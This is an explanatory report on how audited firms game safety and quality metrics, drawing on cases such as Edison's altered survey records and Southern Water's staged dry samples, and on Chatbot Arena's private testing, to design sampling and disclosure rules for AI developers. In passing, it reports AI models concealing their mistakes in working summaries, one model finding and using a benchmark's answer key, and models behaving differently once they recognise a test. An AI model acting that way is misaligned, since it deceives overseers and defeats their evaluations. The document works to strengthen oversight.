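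Edison undercounted serious injuries as well. It had announced an 8% fall in recordable injuries for 1998, but an internal audit found more than 100 missing cases, which turned the fall into a rise of at least 4%.

Some of these errors came from poor record-keeping, and others from pressure on staff. Supervisors could lose pay or face discipline if their groups had many injuries, and some encouraged or tolerated injured employees treating themselves, seeing their own doctors or recording time off as holiday.

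According to Edison, most planners had never heard of the CPUC's incentive scheme and altered records to protect their own scores. Injury reporting had a similar problem. Edison's separate bonus plan for staff, Results Sharing, was worth up to 6% of a salaried employee's pay and depended partly on safety goals. The CPUC found that these goals had motivated employees to under-report recordable injuries. Edison's own investigators reached much the same conclusion about minor injuries such as sprains. They thought the effect was stronger when a whole group shared a bonus, since reporting an injury would cost colleagues money, and when the bonus grew with each injury-free period. Whoever designs an incentive scheme therefore needs to know how the firm pays its staff, who may be responding to a bonus the designer has never seen.

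### Edison's defence and the 5% problem

Edison accepted that some planners had cheated but argued that the cheating had not affected the results. In 2002 it sent Maritz 83,791 job records. Maritz completed 1,357 surveys, or 1.6%, so a planner would have had to alter about 62 records to affect one survey. Edison traced only nine misreported surveys to employees' phone numbers, and calculated that the swapped digits it could identify had removed three or four surveys a year.

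The 1.6% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. A small sample reduces the numbers of altered and honest records that affect the survey by the same proportion, so the bias remains.

Suppose 1,000 customers are eligible for the survey, and 660 of them would answer 5 or 5+. The score is 66%, which is inside the dead band, and Edison gets nothing. Now suppose staff remove 50 customers, or 5% of the list, all of whom would have given lower scores. The same 660 happy customers are now part of a list of 950:

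**660 / 950 = 69.5%**

Under the formula, that earns about $4.9 million. The expected score is 69.5% whether Maritz calls all 950 customers or a random 100. If the true score is *p* and staff remove a share *r* of the list, all of them customers who would have given bad ratings, the new score is *p* / (1 − *r*). At Edison's target of 64%, removing 5% of the list this way adds 3.4 points, which moves the score from the middle of the dead band to just above its upper edge.

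It would not have taken much work, either. Five percent of the 83,791 records is about 4,190. Edison had 202 planners in 2002, so each would have needed to spoil about 21 records a year, or fewer than two a month. The real number would be somewhat higher, because Maritz received only a sample of the jobs. Planning was one of four areas, so a gain of 3.5 points there would raise the average by only 0.9. That would still be worth about $1.7 million a year if Edison was already earning a reward below the maximum.

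This shows only that planners could have changed the payment. Edison hired a statistician, Richard Berk, to look for an effect. Berk compared the planners known to have altered records with the rest and concluded that the alterations had made no material difference to the share of top scores. He also expected that, if cheating had inflated the results, they would have climbed until 2003 and dropped sharply once Edison stopped the cheating, but the results did not follow that pattern.

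Edison also commissioned a field test of "selling the survey". At the end of a phone call, staff read customers one of two scripts about the survey, or a neutral one. The scripts made no significant difference to the scores, and most customers did not remember them.

The CPUC rejected all of this. It noted that about half of the experienced planners had retired in 1996 and that the workload then grew, yet satisfaction soon rose well above its earlier level. It dismissed the field test because a stranger reading a script once over the phone is very different from a planner asking for a 5+ at every meeting, with a bonus or even a job at stake. Edison claimed that only a limited number of employees were involved, but its own report had identified at least 36 people in planning and said there were probably others it could not find. The CPUC concluded that manipulation was pervasive in most, if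 not all, district offices.

The CPUC's claims about the field test and the number of people involved were well supported, but its case that cheating caused the rise in scores is weaker. Edison showed that some overworked offices had low scores, as one would expect from honest data, and the CPUC replied that manipulation elsewhere must have been even greater. It is hard to see what evidence could have counted against that theory. Berk's analysis also has problems. If many cheats were never identified, he was partly comparing cheats with other cheats. And Edison had 296 planners in 2004, up from 116 in 1997, so better service could have hidden the drop he was looking for.

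We therefore don't know how much of Edison's reward came from manipulation. The CPUC did not need to know, because it found the data too unreliable to support any reward and ordered Edison to return the money. But it refused to impose the scheme's penalties for poor service, because it thought estimating how bad the service had been would be too speculative. No party asked for a rehearing, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting the Performance-Based Ratemaking Phase 2 Settlement Agreement* (2009). Edison agreed not to propose another satisfaction or employee safety incentive until the end of its 2015 rate-setting cycle.

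Edison and its critics spent years disputing the effect of missing and altered records, and nobody could settle the question from the records that remained. A payer can avoid much of this argument by agreeing in advance that the firm must show its list was complete before it gets paid.

### Do injury bonuses suppress reports elsewhere?

Edison's investigators blamed bonuses for some of the missing injuries, but the evidence from other workplaces is thin. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Congress's audit office, estimated that 22% of American manufacturers rewarded workers for low injury rates. GAO found only two studies of whether such schemes affected reporting, and both concluded that they did not. The experts and industry officials it interviewed nevertheless suspected that rewards for low rates could discourage reporting. GAO also mentions BP's Texas City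 refinery, where bonuses depended partly on low injury rates. An explosion there in 2005 killed 15 workers, and an independent panel later found that workers had feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. That doesn't show that the bonuses discouraged reporting, since workers can fear reprisals without any bonus.

A later survey suggests that punishment affects reporting more than rewards do. In *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*, Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013) asked 1,020 apprentices around St. Louis and Chicago how often injuries on their current site got reported, and whether their employer used various rewards and punishments. On sites that disciplined injured workers, 24% of apprentices said that people reported injuries always or most of the time, compared with 48% elsewhere. On sites that rewarded individuals for avoiding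 injury, 56% said so, compared with 45% elsewhere. Rewards for supervisors made no difference.

Sites with rewards had more reporting, which suggests that bonuses do not always suppress reports. However, employers that give safety prizes may also take safety more seriously in other ways, and the apprentices were estimating what their co-workers did. One apprentice described crews hiding injuries to get a bonus after 100 days, the same problem Edison had. Another thought prizes made people more careful.

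This evidence suggests that bonuses for low injury rates can suppress reports but don't always. Edison's supervisors also faced discipline when their groups had many injuries, so that case can't isolate the effect of bonuses. For AI developers, the carpenters' answers are a reason to worry at least as much about punishing engineers who report incidents as about paying bonuses for low counts.

### Drawing the sample for an AI developer

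Edison's experience suggests that when payment depends on a safety score, an outsider should draw the cases from a complete log, the firm should record and count every exclusion, and nobody who gains from the score should be able to edit the list of cases.

AI developers have an advantage over Edison here, because computers can log every agent run automatically. But an outside investigator can still have an incomplete list. METR's investigation of OpenAI, for example, missed the wiki episode because the period it covered began too late.

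Most of Edison's problems have plausible counterparts at an AI developer:

| What happened at Edison | What could happen at an AI developer | A safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Meter readers chose which conversations to record | Reviewers see only the runs that staff or a monitor flagged | The system gives every run a number when it starts |
| Planners entered phone numbers that Maritz would reject | A product team labels bad runs as debugging or technical failures | The outsider reads a random sample of the excluded runs |
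| Planners listed the happiest person on a project | The developer submits runs from its most cautious customers | The outsider draws run numbers at random from all customers |
| Staff told customers which score to give | The developer's instructions tell the model that someone will grade the run | The outsider draws from ordinary runs that have already finished |
| Nobody collected all the first-aid cases | Some internal tools run agents without logging them | The outsider compares the log with records of computing use |

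Numbering runs when they start means that deleting one leaves a gap in the sequence, even if the run crashed or an engineer stopped it halfway. The developer could also send the outsider each day's run count and a cryptographic fingerprint of the log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later changed a record. The outsider would not need to read the log at that point. Staff could still correct mistakes by adding a note and leaving the original entry in place.

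The agents shouldn't be able to edit the log either. During training, as described earlier, instances of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions for concealing mistakes into their own working summaries. A reviewer who relied on those summaries would, like Maritz, be accurately scoring a list written by those under review.

Exclusions are a bigger problem for a safety metric than they were for Edison's survey, because failures are usually rarer. About a third of Edison's customers gave a failing score, so removing 5% of the list could hide only some of those failures. If an agent acts without authorisation in 2% of its runs, removing those runs produces a perfect record. A filter for crashed or duplicate runs could easily remove more than 2% for legitimate reasons, so a payer needs to compare the number of exclusions with the number of failures. A developer that reports 10 failures in 9,500 runs and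 excludes another 500 has not shown that its failure rate is about 0.1%.

Some exclusions will be unavoidable, for instance because a customer's contract may forbid outsiders from reading its data. The outsider can still draw runs by number, without seeing their contents, and then read the permitted ones on the developer's computers. The developer would report the rest as exclusions, with reasons, so that a sudden increase in exclusions is visible.

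Random sampling also makes the payer less dependent on how hard the developer looks for incidents. When an outside reviewer reads runs that nobody has flagged, the estimate depends on the reviewer's own detection rate and is unaffected by the developer's disclosure rate. But a simple random sample is poor at finding rare events. If the reviewer reads 1,000 runs and finds no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. For a developer with 10 million runs a month, that would be up to 30,000 incidents.

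The reviewer can find more incidents by sampling riskier runs more heavily. Suppose 100,000 of those 10 million runs give an agent broad permissions and internet access, and 500 of them involve an incident. A reviewer who reads 2,000 runs drawn from all 10 million can expect to find 0.1 of these incidents, which usually means finding none. If all 2,000 come from the riskier group, the reviewer can expect to find 10, and can multiply by 50 to estimate the total of 500. The reviewer still needs a smaller sample of the other runs, in case incidents are happening there unexpectedly. The reviewer should also sort the runs into the two groups using logged permissions, because a developer that assigned the labels itself could move its worst runs into the group that reviewers rarely read.

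## Keeping test dates secret and deciding what a missing result counts as

A random sample from a complete list can still mislead if the people being tested know when the sampler is coming. Between 2010 and 2017, staff at Southern Water, which treats sewage in the south-east of England, worked out when samplers would visit and made sure there was nothing to sample. The rules then allowed the company to record those visits as passes.

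The passes were worth money because Ofwat, the economic regulator for water in England and Wales, penalises companies that miss certain targets. When it reviews prices every five years, it reduces the amount those companies may collect from their customers. One target was the share of treatment works that met the limits in their environmental permits. In its final decision on the case, Ofwat (2019) concluded that Southern Water had avoided £75 million in these penalties.

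### How staff arranged an empty pipe

A treatment works cleans sewage before releasing it into a river or the sea, and a sampler checks the treated water as it leaves. In 2009 the Environment Agency, which issues the permits, made the companies responsible for this sampling, an arrangement called operator self-monitoring. About 300 of Southern Water's 365 works had numerical limits to meet.

Sometimes a sampler arrives and no water is flowing, perhaps because the works serves only a few houses or is under repair. The Environment Agency's guidance told companies to assume that the sample would have passed, and did not ask them to try again. The same works also had to provide samples under a European directive on urban waste water, and for those the company had to come back another day if nothing was flowing.

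Since 2010, the guidance had also told companies to keep sampling dates from the staff who ran the works. Southern Water's own manual largely followed the guidance, but the company scheduled the directive sample before the self-monitoring one, which gave staff 24 hours' notice of the second. One employee wrote in 2015, "Osm [operator self-monitoring] always taken after urban". Staff also passed around lists of when the next sample was due. As late as December 2017, operational staff received sampling dates with instructions to keep them confidential or delete them.

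Once staff knew roughly when to expect the sampler, they stopped the flow by sending sewage to another works by tanker, recirculating treated water inside the plant, diverting sewage into storm tanks too early, or turning off pumping stations upstream. At Warnham, tankers were on site by February 18, 2013, when a report predicted a sample that week. The sampler came on February 26 and found no flow. The prediction didn't have to be exact, because the tankers could keep working until the visit was over.

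A works fails only after a set number of bad samples, so staff at Warnham could concentrate on the visits that mattered most. The works had already failed some samples, and one more failure would probably have made it fail overall.

Companies were supposed to photograph each dry outlet, with the date and time. At Southern Water such a photograph could be genuine, since there really was no water, but the company falsified the reasons it gave the Environment Agency for the missing flow.

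### What the empty visits hid

Southern Water later reviewed all 584 visits between 2010 and 2017 at which a sampler had found no flow. It used emails, tanker records and sensor data to judge how likely it was that staff had staged the lack of flow each time. It rated 99 cases as high probability and 71 as medium.

Some of the other 414 visits may not have been genuine. The company put a visit in the low category if it had a good innocent explanation, but also if there was little or no evidence either way. Missing evidence counted in the company's favour, much as missing samples had, so 170 may be an underestimate. Southern Water sorted the visits itself, and consultants checked the method.

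The company then recalculated how many works had failed their permits. The table shows the effect and the penalties Ofwat calculated from the restated figures. Ofwat had originally charged nothing on this measure.

| Year | Failing works reported | With high-probability cases | With medium-probability cases too | Restated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011-12 | 10 of 277 | 10 | 10 | £25.89 million |
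| 2012-13 | 7 of 277 | 7 | 7 | £6.51 million |
| 2013-14 | 5 of 298 | 11 | 12 | £25.69 million |
| 2014-15 | 3 of 295 | 5 | 6 | £0 |
| 2015-16 | 2 of 293 | 6 | 6 | £0 |
| 2016-17 | 2 of 293 | 2 | 3 | £0 |
| 2017-18 | 2 of 309 | 3 | 4 | £0 |

From 2013-14 onwards, the number of failures more than doubles, from 14 to 31. In its report for 2015-16, Southern Water had called its compliance the best in the company's history.

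The penalties in the first two rows are puzzling because the number of failures in those years did not change. Ofwat refers readers to its table of penalty rates, but that table covers only 2015 to 2020 and caps the penalty on this measure at £16.80 million a year, so the £25.89 million figure can't have come from it.

The rules for the earlier period offer a likelier explanation. Ofwat had told companies that it would claw money back if their performance was worse than "stable" in 2014, as it recalled in a dispute with Bristol Water (Ofwat, 2015). Ofwat's *Final price control determination notice* (2014) for Yorkshire Water applied this rule to the same measure of treatment works. Yorkshire had breached its limit in two earlier years, and Ofwat agreed not to penalise either breach if 2014-15 was stable. Southern Water had reported 98.98% compliance for 2014-15, just better than the reference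 level of 98.6%, but the restated figure was 98.31% or lower. If Ofwat treated the two companies alike, the restated result would have brought back Southern Water's penalties for the earlier years.

This explanation doesn't account for Ofwat's treatment of a second measure, which weighted each works by the population it served. On that measure, Ofwat had already charged Southern Water for the same three years even though the company reported a perfect 2014-15. But if the explanation is right, two extra failing works in one year exposed the company to £58 million in penalties for the three years before. A rule that waives penalties for earlier failures if the last year is good gives companies a strong incentive to manipulate that year's samples.

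The rest of the £75 million came from the population measure in 2015-16. Southern Water had reported that compliant works served 100% of the population, but the restated figure was 97.41%, which was low enough for the maximum penalty of £16.80 million. The number of failing works rose from two to six in the same year, but this brought no penalty under the other measure because the result was still within its dead band.

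### Repeated misreporting by water companies

Ofwat had already fined Southern Water £20.3 million in 2008, nearly all of it for deliberately misreporting customer service figures. The staged visits go back to at least 2010, so they started either before the fine or within about two years after it.

Ofwat also fined Severn Trent Water 2.9% of turnover in 2008 for misreporting. The same year, after a Serious Fraud Office prosecution, a criminal court fined Severn Trent £2 million for giving Ofwat false leakage figures earlier in the decade.

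Ofwat found that Welsh Water had understated both its leakage and its customers' water use for five years, and proposed a package worth £40 million to customers. The problem lay in how the company produced and supervised its figures, so secret test dates would not have helped. Welsh Water itself found and reported the errors, through checks that Ofwat's data rules required.

In July 2025, the British government announced that it would replace operator self-monitoring with a more open system. That should make it harder for companies to control the samples, but it won't be enough if the new samplers also keep to a predictable timetable or if a dry outlet still counts as a pass. Ofwat (2026) confirmed in February that Southern Water had finished the work it promised in 2019, including more than 1,000 actions at 293 treatment works. The company has also had to give further undertakings about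 its wider wastewater duties.

### Making the timing hard to predict

Organisations can behave differently on test days without a scheme as elaborate as Southern Water's tankers. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, studied American air quality monitors that run only once every six days, on a public schedule. Independent satellite estimates showed that pollution was about 1.6% lower on average on monitored days than on other days. The gap was larger when an area was at greater risk of breaking the legal limit. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to organise the improvement.

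This could happen even with working monitors and accurate readings. Zou could find the gap only because the satellites also measured pollution on days when nobody expected a test.

A payer can make test dates unpredictable by deciding at random each day whether to test. Suppose a treatment works needs about 12 samples a year. If the sampler comes once a month, staff who are visited on the third know they are safe until the following month. If a computer instead gives the works a 12 in 365 chance of a visit every morning, a visit yesterday doesn't change the chance of one today. Staff who wanted a dry outlet for every visit would have to keep the tankers running all year.

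The drawback is that the number of visits will vary, usually between about 5 and 19 a year. A payer who needs at least 12 can raise the daily chance of a visit. With an average of 20 visits a year, the works would get 12 or more in about 98% of years.

The schedule also has to be kept secret from anyone who could exploit it. At Southern Water, the directorate that ran the treatment works was also responsible for auditing them and verifying their data. The company has since promised to separate these responsibilities, make its sampling less predictable and keep the programme confidential.

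An AI developer can keep the questions and dates of its pre-release tests from the team that trains the model. An outside tester can go further by testing the model through ordinary customer accounts on random days after release. The developer would then have to make the model behave well for every customer, since any of them might be the tester. Testing on several days also helps when developers change a model after release, because a single test on a known date covers only the version in use that day.

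### When the model recognises the test

Secret dates can keep people from knowing that a test is coming, but an AI model can sometimes tell from the test itself that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had noticed something odd about the questions in BrowseComp, a web research benchmark. The model guessed which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it.

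Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, collect this and other evidence. By interpreting a model's internal activity, Anthropic found signs that the model thought it was being tested in about 26% of problems on a coding benchmark, 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, and under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. In a different evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 said it might be in a test in roughly 9% of transcripts. These percentages come from different tests, so we can't compare them directly, but they suggest that a tester who looks only for explicit remarks will miss some cases.

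Work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. A model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about whether it was in a test, and fewer when they added such reasoning. Training against covert behaviour reduced it but also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from models getting better at recognising tests.

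Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the gap directly:

**evaluation differential = rate in tests − rate in ordinary use**

The differential is the rate of a behavior in tests minus its rate in ordinary use. To estimate it, an auditor gives the model the same tasks in two settings, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and scores both in the same way. In a hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the limit is 10%. If other evidence indicates a differential of −20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 5 − (−20), or 25%, which is over the limit even though the model passes the test.

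Running more tests won't reveal that a model behaves well only when tested. Suppose one model behaves well in every test and badly in all ordinary use, and another behaves well half the time in both. If an evaluator mixes the two settings equally and publishes only an average, both models score 50%. If the evaluator uses only test-like settings, the first model scores 100% no matter how many times it is tested.

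A test that a model can recognise can still show that the model is able to carry out a dangerous task, at least under the test's conditions. But it gives a weaker estimate of how often the model misbehaves, and a finding that the model stays below some limit may be the opposite of the truth. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect this reversal mainly for behaviour that a model can suppress, such as deception or hiding its abilities. Payers would most like to reward good results on this kind of behaviour, but they should avoid tying money to those results unless someone has compared the tests with ordinary use.

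Such a comparison isn't always possible, because some tests, such as an elaborate scenario built to tempt an agent into sabotage, have no counterpart in ordinary use. In those cases Vishwarupe and colleagues would leave the safety claim undetermined.

If testers counted every run in which a model mentions a test as a failure, a developer could improve its score by training the model to stop mentioning tests, and the testers would lose a useful warning. It would be better to rerun the task in a more realistic form and publish how often the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

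### When the developer knows the questions

If a test's questions are public, a developer can also train a model on them, or on very similar ones, and raise the score without making the model safer elsewhere. This can happen by accident, because copies of well-known benchmarks are all over the internet and can end up in the training data. It's hard to tell from a score alone whether this has happened, as with the xAI model that scored just under the company's limit for lying.

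An outsider can write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and test the model on them. If the model passes 95% of the published questions and 80% of the new ones, the payer should use the 80% figure. The outsider should first try the new questions on other models, in case they are harder.

To test a model on the developer's servers, however, the outsider has to send it the secret questions, and the developer may be able to read them in its logs. Unless the two sides have some way to prevent this, the outsider should assume that each question works only once. A payer therefore has to budget for a steady supply of new tests rather than a single large set.

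### What a missing result should count as

Suppose a payer schedules 100 safety tests of an AI model and requires a pass rate of 90%. The model passes 80 and fails 5. The other 15 produce no result because the run crashed or the developer's system was unavailable. Whether the developer meets the target depends on how the payer counts those 15.

| Rule for the 15 missing results | Calculation | Pass rate | Meets the target? |
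|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 95 / 100 | 95% | Yes |
| Leave them out | 80 / 85 | 94% | Yes |
| Run them again, with 9 passes and 6 failures | 89 / 100 | 89% | No |
| Count them as failures | 80 / 100 | 80% | No |

If the results were missing by chance, the repeats should have gone about as well as the other tests, with roughly 14 passes and one failure. The six failures suggest that results were more likely to go missing when the model would have failed the test.

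The incentive to skip a test depends on the credit that a missing result earns. If a model has a 60% chance of passing, skipping the test is worth:

**credit for a missing result − chance of passing**

If a missing result counts as a pass, skipping a test with a 60% chance of success gains 0.4 of a pass on average. This rule applied to Southern Water's self-monitoring samples, and it made skipping worthwhile whenever there was any chance of failure. If the payer leaves missing results out of the calculation, skipping helps when the skipped test is less likely to succeed than the rest. If missing results count as failures, skipping never helps.

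Counting every missing result as a failure can be unfair, though. Some treatment works really do run dry, and many of the 414 visits in Southern Water's low category were probably genuine. Rerunning the test is fairer and removes most of the gain from missing it, provided that the new date is also a surprise, so the firm can't use the delay to prepare. Southern Water has rescheduled its missed samples since January 2018. For an AI developer, a reasonable rule would be to repeat a missing test once, without notice, and count it as a failure if there is still no result. If the outside tester caused the problem, the tester should keep trying.

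Some missed measurements can't be made later, such as a week's spills from a storm overflow whose monitor was broken. These overflows release untreated sewage when heavy rain fills the sewers. For its performance target on spills, Ofwat proposed adding 50 spills a year for each overflow without a working monitor. Southern Water (2023) objected that this would encourage the wrong behaviour. It preferred to leave out monitors that had worked less than 90% of the time, as the Environment Agency did. It argued that dividing by fewer overflows would raise the average, which would give companies a reason to keep monitors working.

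That argument works only if the company still has to count the spills recorded by the monitors it leaves out. If a company has ten overflows, nine that spill 20 times a year and one that spills 100 times, the true average is 28. If the monitor on the worst overflow breaks and the company leaves that overflow out, the average falls to 20. Under Ofwat's rule, the company counts 50 assumed spills instead of the 100 real ones, which makes the average 23, so it still gains from the broken monitor. If the monitor on one of the other nine overflows breaks instead, the same rule raises the average to 31.

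A single assumed figure is therefore too harsh on some outages and too lenient on others. The payer could base the figure on each overflow's history, such as its worst recent year. Southern Water also asked for a tolerance of two to four spills a year to allow for ordinary breakdowns. Some tolerance is sensible, as long as companies can't save it for their worst sites.

A less obvious kind of missing result occurs in AI tests when the agent never reaches the decision being tested. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent will delete files without permission, and builds a task that gives it the chance halfway through. Out of 1,000 runs, the agent gives up early in 600, reaches the files in 400 and deletes them in 20. The deletion rate is 2% of all runs, but 5% of the runs where the agent had the chance. The other 600 runs don't show what the agent would have done. If the payer counts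 them as passes, a less capable agent will look safer, and its deletion rate may jump when a later version gets further into the task. The tester should report both rates and run more trials until enough of them reach the decision.

The same idea could give developers a reason to monitor more of what their agents do. A payer that counts only known incidents in effect assumes that nothing went wrong in unmonitored runs. Suppose a developer has a million runs with 100 incidents spread evenly among them, and its monitor catches every incident in the runs it covers. The developer finds 20 incidents if it monitors 20% of runs and 60 if it monitors 60%.

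Now suppose the payer assumes 200 incidents per million unmonitored runs. At 20% coverage, the developer's total is 20 found plus 160 assumed, or 180. At 60% coverage, it is 60 plus 80, or 140. The total falls as the developer monitors more, and this holds whenever the assumed rate is higher than the real one. The payer therefore doesn't need to know the real rate exactly, only to assume one that is clearly higher.

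A developer could still game this rule by attaching a cheap monitor that covers every run but detects almost nothing. To prevent that, the payer would have to measure the monitor's detection rate, for example by having an outsider plant known incidents among ordinary runs on days the developer can't predict.

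## Stopping developers from publishing only their best results

Even when an outsider chooses the cases and keeps the dates secret, the developer may decide which results the public sees. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of passing a safety test on any one attempt, and the developer keeps testing until it passes, up to five times. The developer then has a 67% chance of getting a pass to publish. The pass is real, and an auditor who checked it against the log of that run would find nothing wrong.

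### Why silence ought to count as bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that buyers can defeat this kind of selective reporting by being suspicious. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who can hide any of several pieces of data about a product but cannot lie, for instance because the buyer can check each claim. Milgrom proves that the salesman ends up revealing everything that matters to the buyer's decision, and credits Grossman with essentially the same proof.

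Suppose five AI developers have taken the same safety test and scored 95%, 85%, 75%, 65% and 55%. A customer knows these scores, but not which developer got which. If nobody publishes, the customer assumes that each developer scored the average, 75%. The developers with 95% and 85% would look better if they published, so they do. The other three now average 65%, so the developer with 75% publishes too. The remaining two average 60%, so the developer with 65% also publishes. Only the developer with 55% has no reason to publish, and the customer can work out its score anyway.

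The argument needs four premises:

- **The customer knows that each developer has a result.** This is often false in AI, because outsiders rarely know which tests a company has run.
- **Developers can prove their results cheaply and cannot lie about them.** An outside tester who confirms the scores can make this roughly true.
- **Every developer wants to look as good as possible, and everyone agrees on what looks good.** This mostly holds for tests of misconduct. It's less clear for tests of dangerous abilities, since a high score for hacking may worry a regulator and impress a customer.
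- **The customer draws the worst reasonable conclusion from silence.** A regulator with a checklist might do this, but someone choosing a chatbot probably won't notice that a test is missing.

Milgrom recognized that the argument holds only if the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested a model in which the buyer can't tell how many pieces of data the salesman has, but did not pursue it.

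### How bad results stay hidden

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information like earnings forecasts, whose release would affect the share price but not the company's future earnings. One explanation is that shareholders don't know whether a manager has a forecast, so a manager who withholds a bad one can appear not to have one.

To see how this changes the example, suppose there are 100 developers and only 50 have run the test. Ten of them got each of the five scores. The other 50 would also have averaged 75%, but they have no result and no way to prove it. The 30 developers with scores of 75% or more publish. The 20 with 65% or 55% say nothing, and the customer can't distinguish them from the 50 that never ran the test. The customer's best estimate for a silent developer is:

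**(50 × 75 + 20 × 60) / 70 = 70.7%**

A developer that hides a score of 55% is therefore treated as if it had scored about 71%, even though the customer is suspicious and has done the arithmetic correctly. No developer gains by changing its decision, because publishing a 75% is better than being assumed to have 70.7%, and publishing a 65% is worse. Developers that never ran the test lose out, since the customer lowers its estimate of them from 75% to 70.7% in case they are hiding a low score.

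If 90 of the 100 developers had run the test, with 18 getting each score, only those that scored 55% would withhold their result. The customer's estimate for a silent developer would fall to 62%. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* found the same pattern in a later model, in which firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has any information. A payer can therefore get developers to disclose many bad results just by finding out which tests took place.

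A developer can still hide bad results if others know that it ran tests but not how many. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) considers a fund manager who can hide early losses by claiming a shorter trading record. A developer could similarly publish its test results from March and never mention the bad ones from January.

In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer has time to consider only a few of the salesman's data points, and the salesman shows the best ones. The buyer should then assume that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If a developer runs 20 tests and highlights three, a reader can likewise assume that the other 17 results are no better than the worst of the three, but only if the reader knows that the developer ran 20.

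### The best of 27 runs

A developer can also benefit from choosing among results that differ only by luck. Suppose it tests several equally safe variants of a model, the scores vary independently, and the noise follows a normal distribution. On average, the best score will be:

**true level + c × standard deviation**

where c depends on the number of variants:

| Variants tested | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 50 | 100 |
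|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

Suppose 27 variants would each pass 80% of tasks in the long run, and the test has 400 tasks. The standard deviation of a score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 percentage points, so the best variant will score about 84%. If a payer sets a target of 83%, a single variant has about a 7% chance of reaching it by luck, but the chance that at least one of the 27 reaches it is about 87%.

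In practice the variants will differ, so choosing the highest scorer is a sensible way to find a good one. If their true pass rates also have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 85.7%, but that variant's true pass rate will average about 82.8%, so half of its lead over the average variant is luck. The developer can remove the luck by testing the winner again on new tasks and publishing only the second score.

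A developer can also get this advantage without 27 models, by analysing the same runs in several ways. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examines how test conditions affect the measured safety of models running inside scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The choice of scoring method could create an apparent effect or reverse it, and the paper lists 29 such choices. Five choices with two options each give 32 possible scores. These scores come from the same runs, so picking the best gains less than picking the best of 32 fresh tests, but calculating them takes almost no extra work.

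### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public ranking that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns these votes into scores that account for each opponent's strength.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that companies could test many unreleased variants under anonymous labels and publish a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had 10 private variants between January and March 2025, while academic labs had none.

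The researchers, most of whom worked at Cohere, a rival developer, tried the method themselves. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the site. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models from other developers ranked between them. When they submitted two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models ranked between them.

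The platform, then called LMArena, disputed much of this. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. That's true, but a company exploits ordinary noise when it publishes the best of several scores.

The two sides also disagreed about how much a company could gain. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but gave inconsistent figures, about 100 points from 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero with more votes.

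The experiment with identical copies supports a figure closer to LMArena's. The scores had margins of error of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 10. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 20 points too high, or less if each copy received more votes. But even a small gain can matter in a crowded ranking, since the 17 points between the two copies were enough to pass four models.

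LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models. It also argued that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is a fair defence of private testing, but it isn't a reason to keep the other variants' scores private.

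There was also some doubt about which model the published score described. Meta's Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, reached second place in April 2025, but users found it less impressive than its rank implied. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, *TechCrunch* suggested that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". If so, more votes would not have made the score an accurate measure of the version people were using.

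If a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena promised to label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, in the policy dated April 30, 2026, extends the label to any model that a company tested anonymously before release, but doesn't specify a number of votes. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. Once it starts testing a public model, it will finish the test and release the score.

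A company can still test several unreleased models, withdraw any of them and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to set a public limit on private variants, perhaps three at a time, but the April 2026 policy does neither.

New votes solve most of the problem for someone who wants to know which released chatbot people prefer, because they replace the lucky score. They are less adequate for safety. If 26 variants failed a test for deception and the 27th passed, a payer would want to know about the failures even if the 27th passed again. Those failures might mean that the developer's training methods usually produce deceptive models, and that a small update could bring the deception back.

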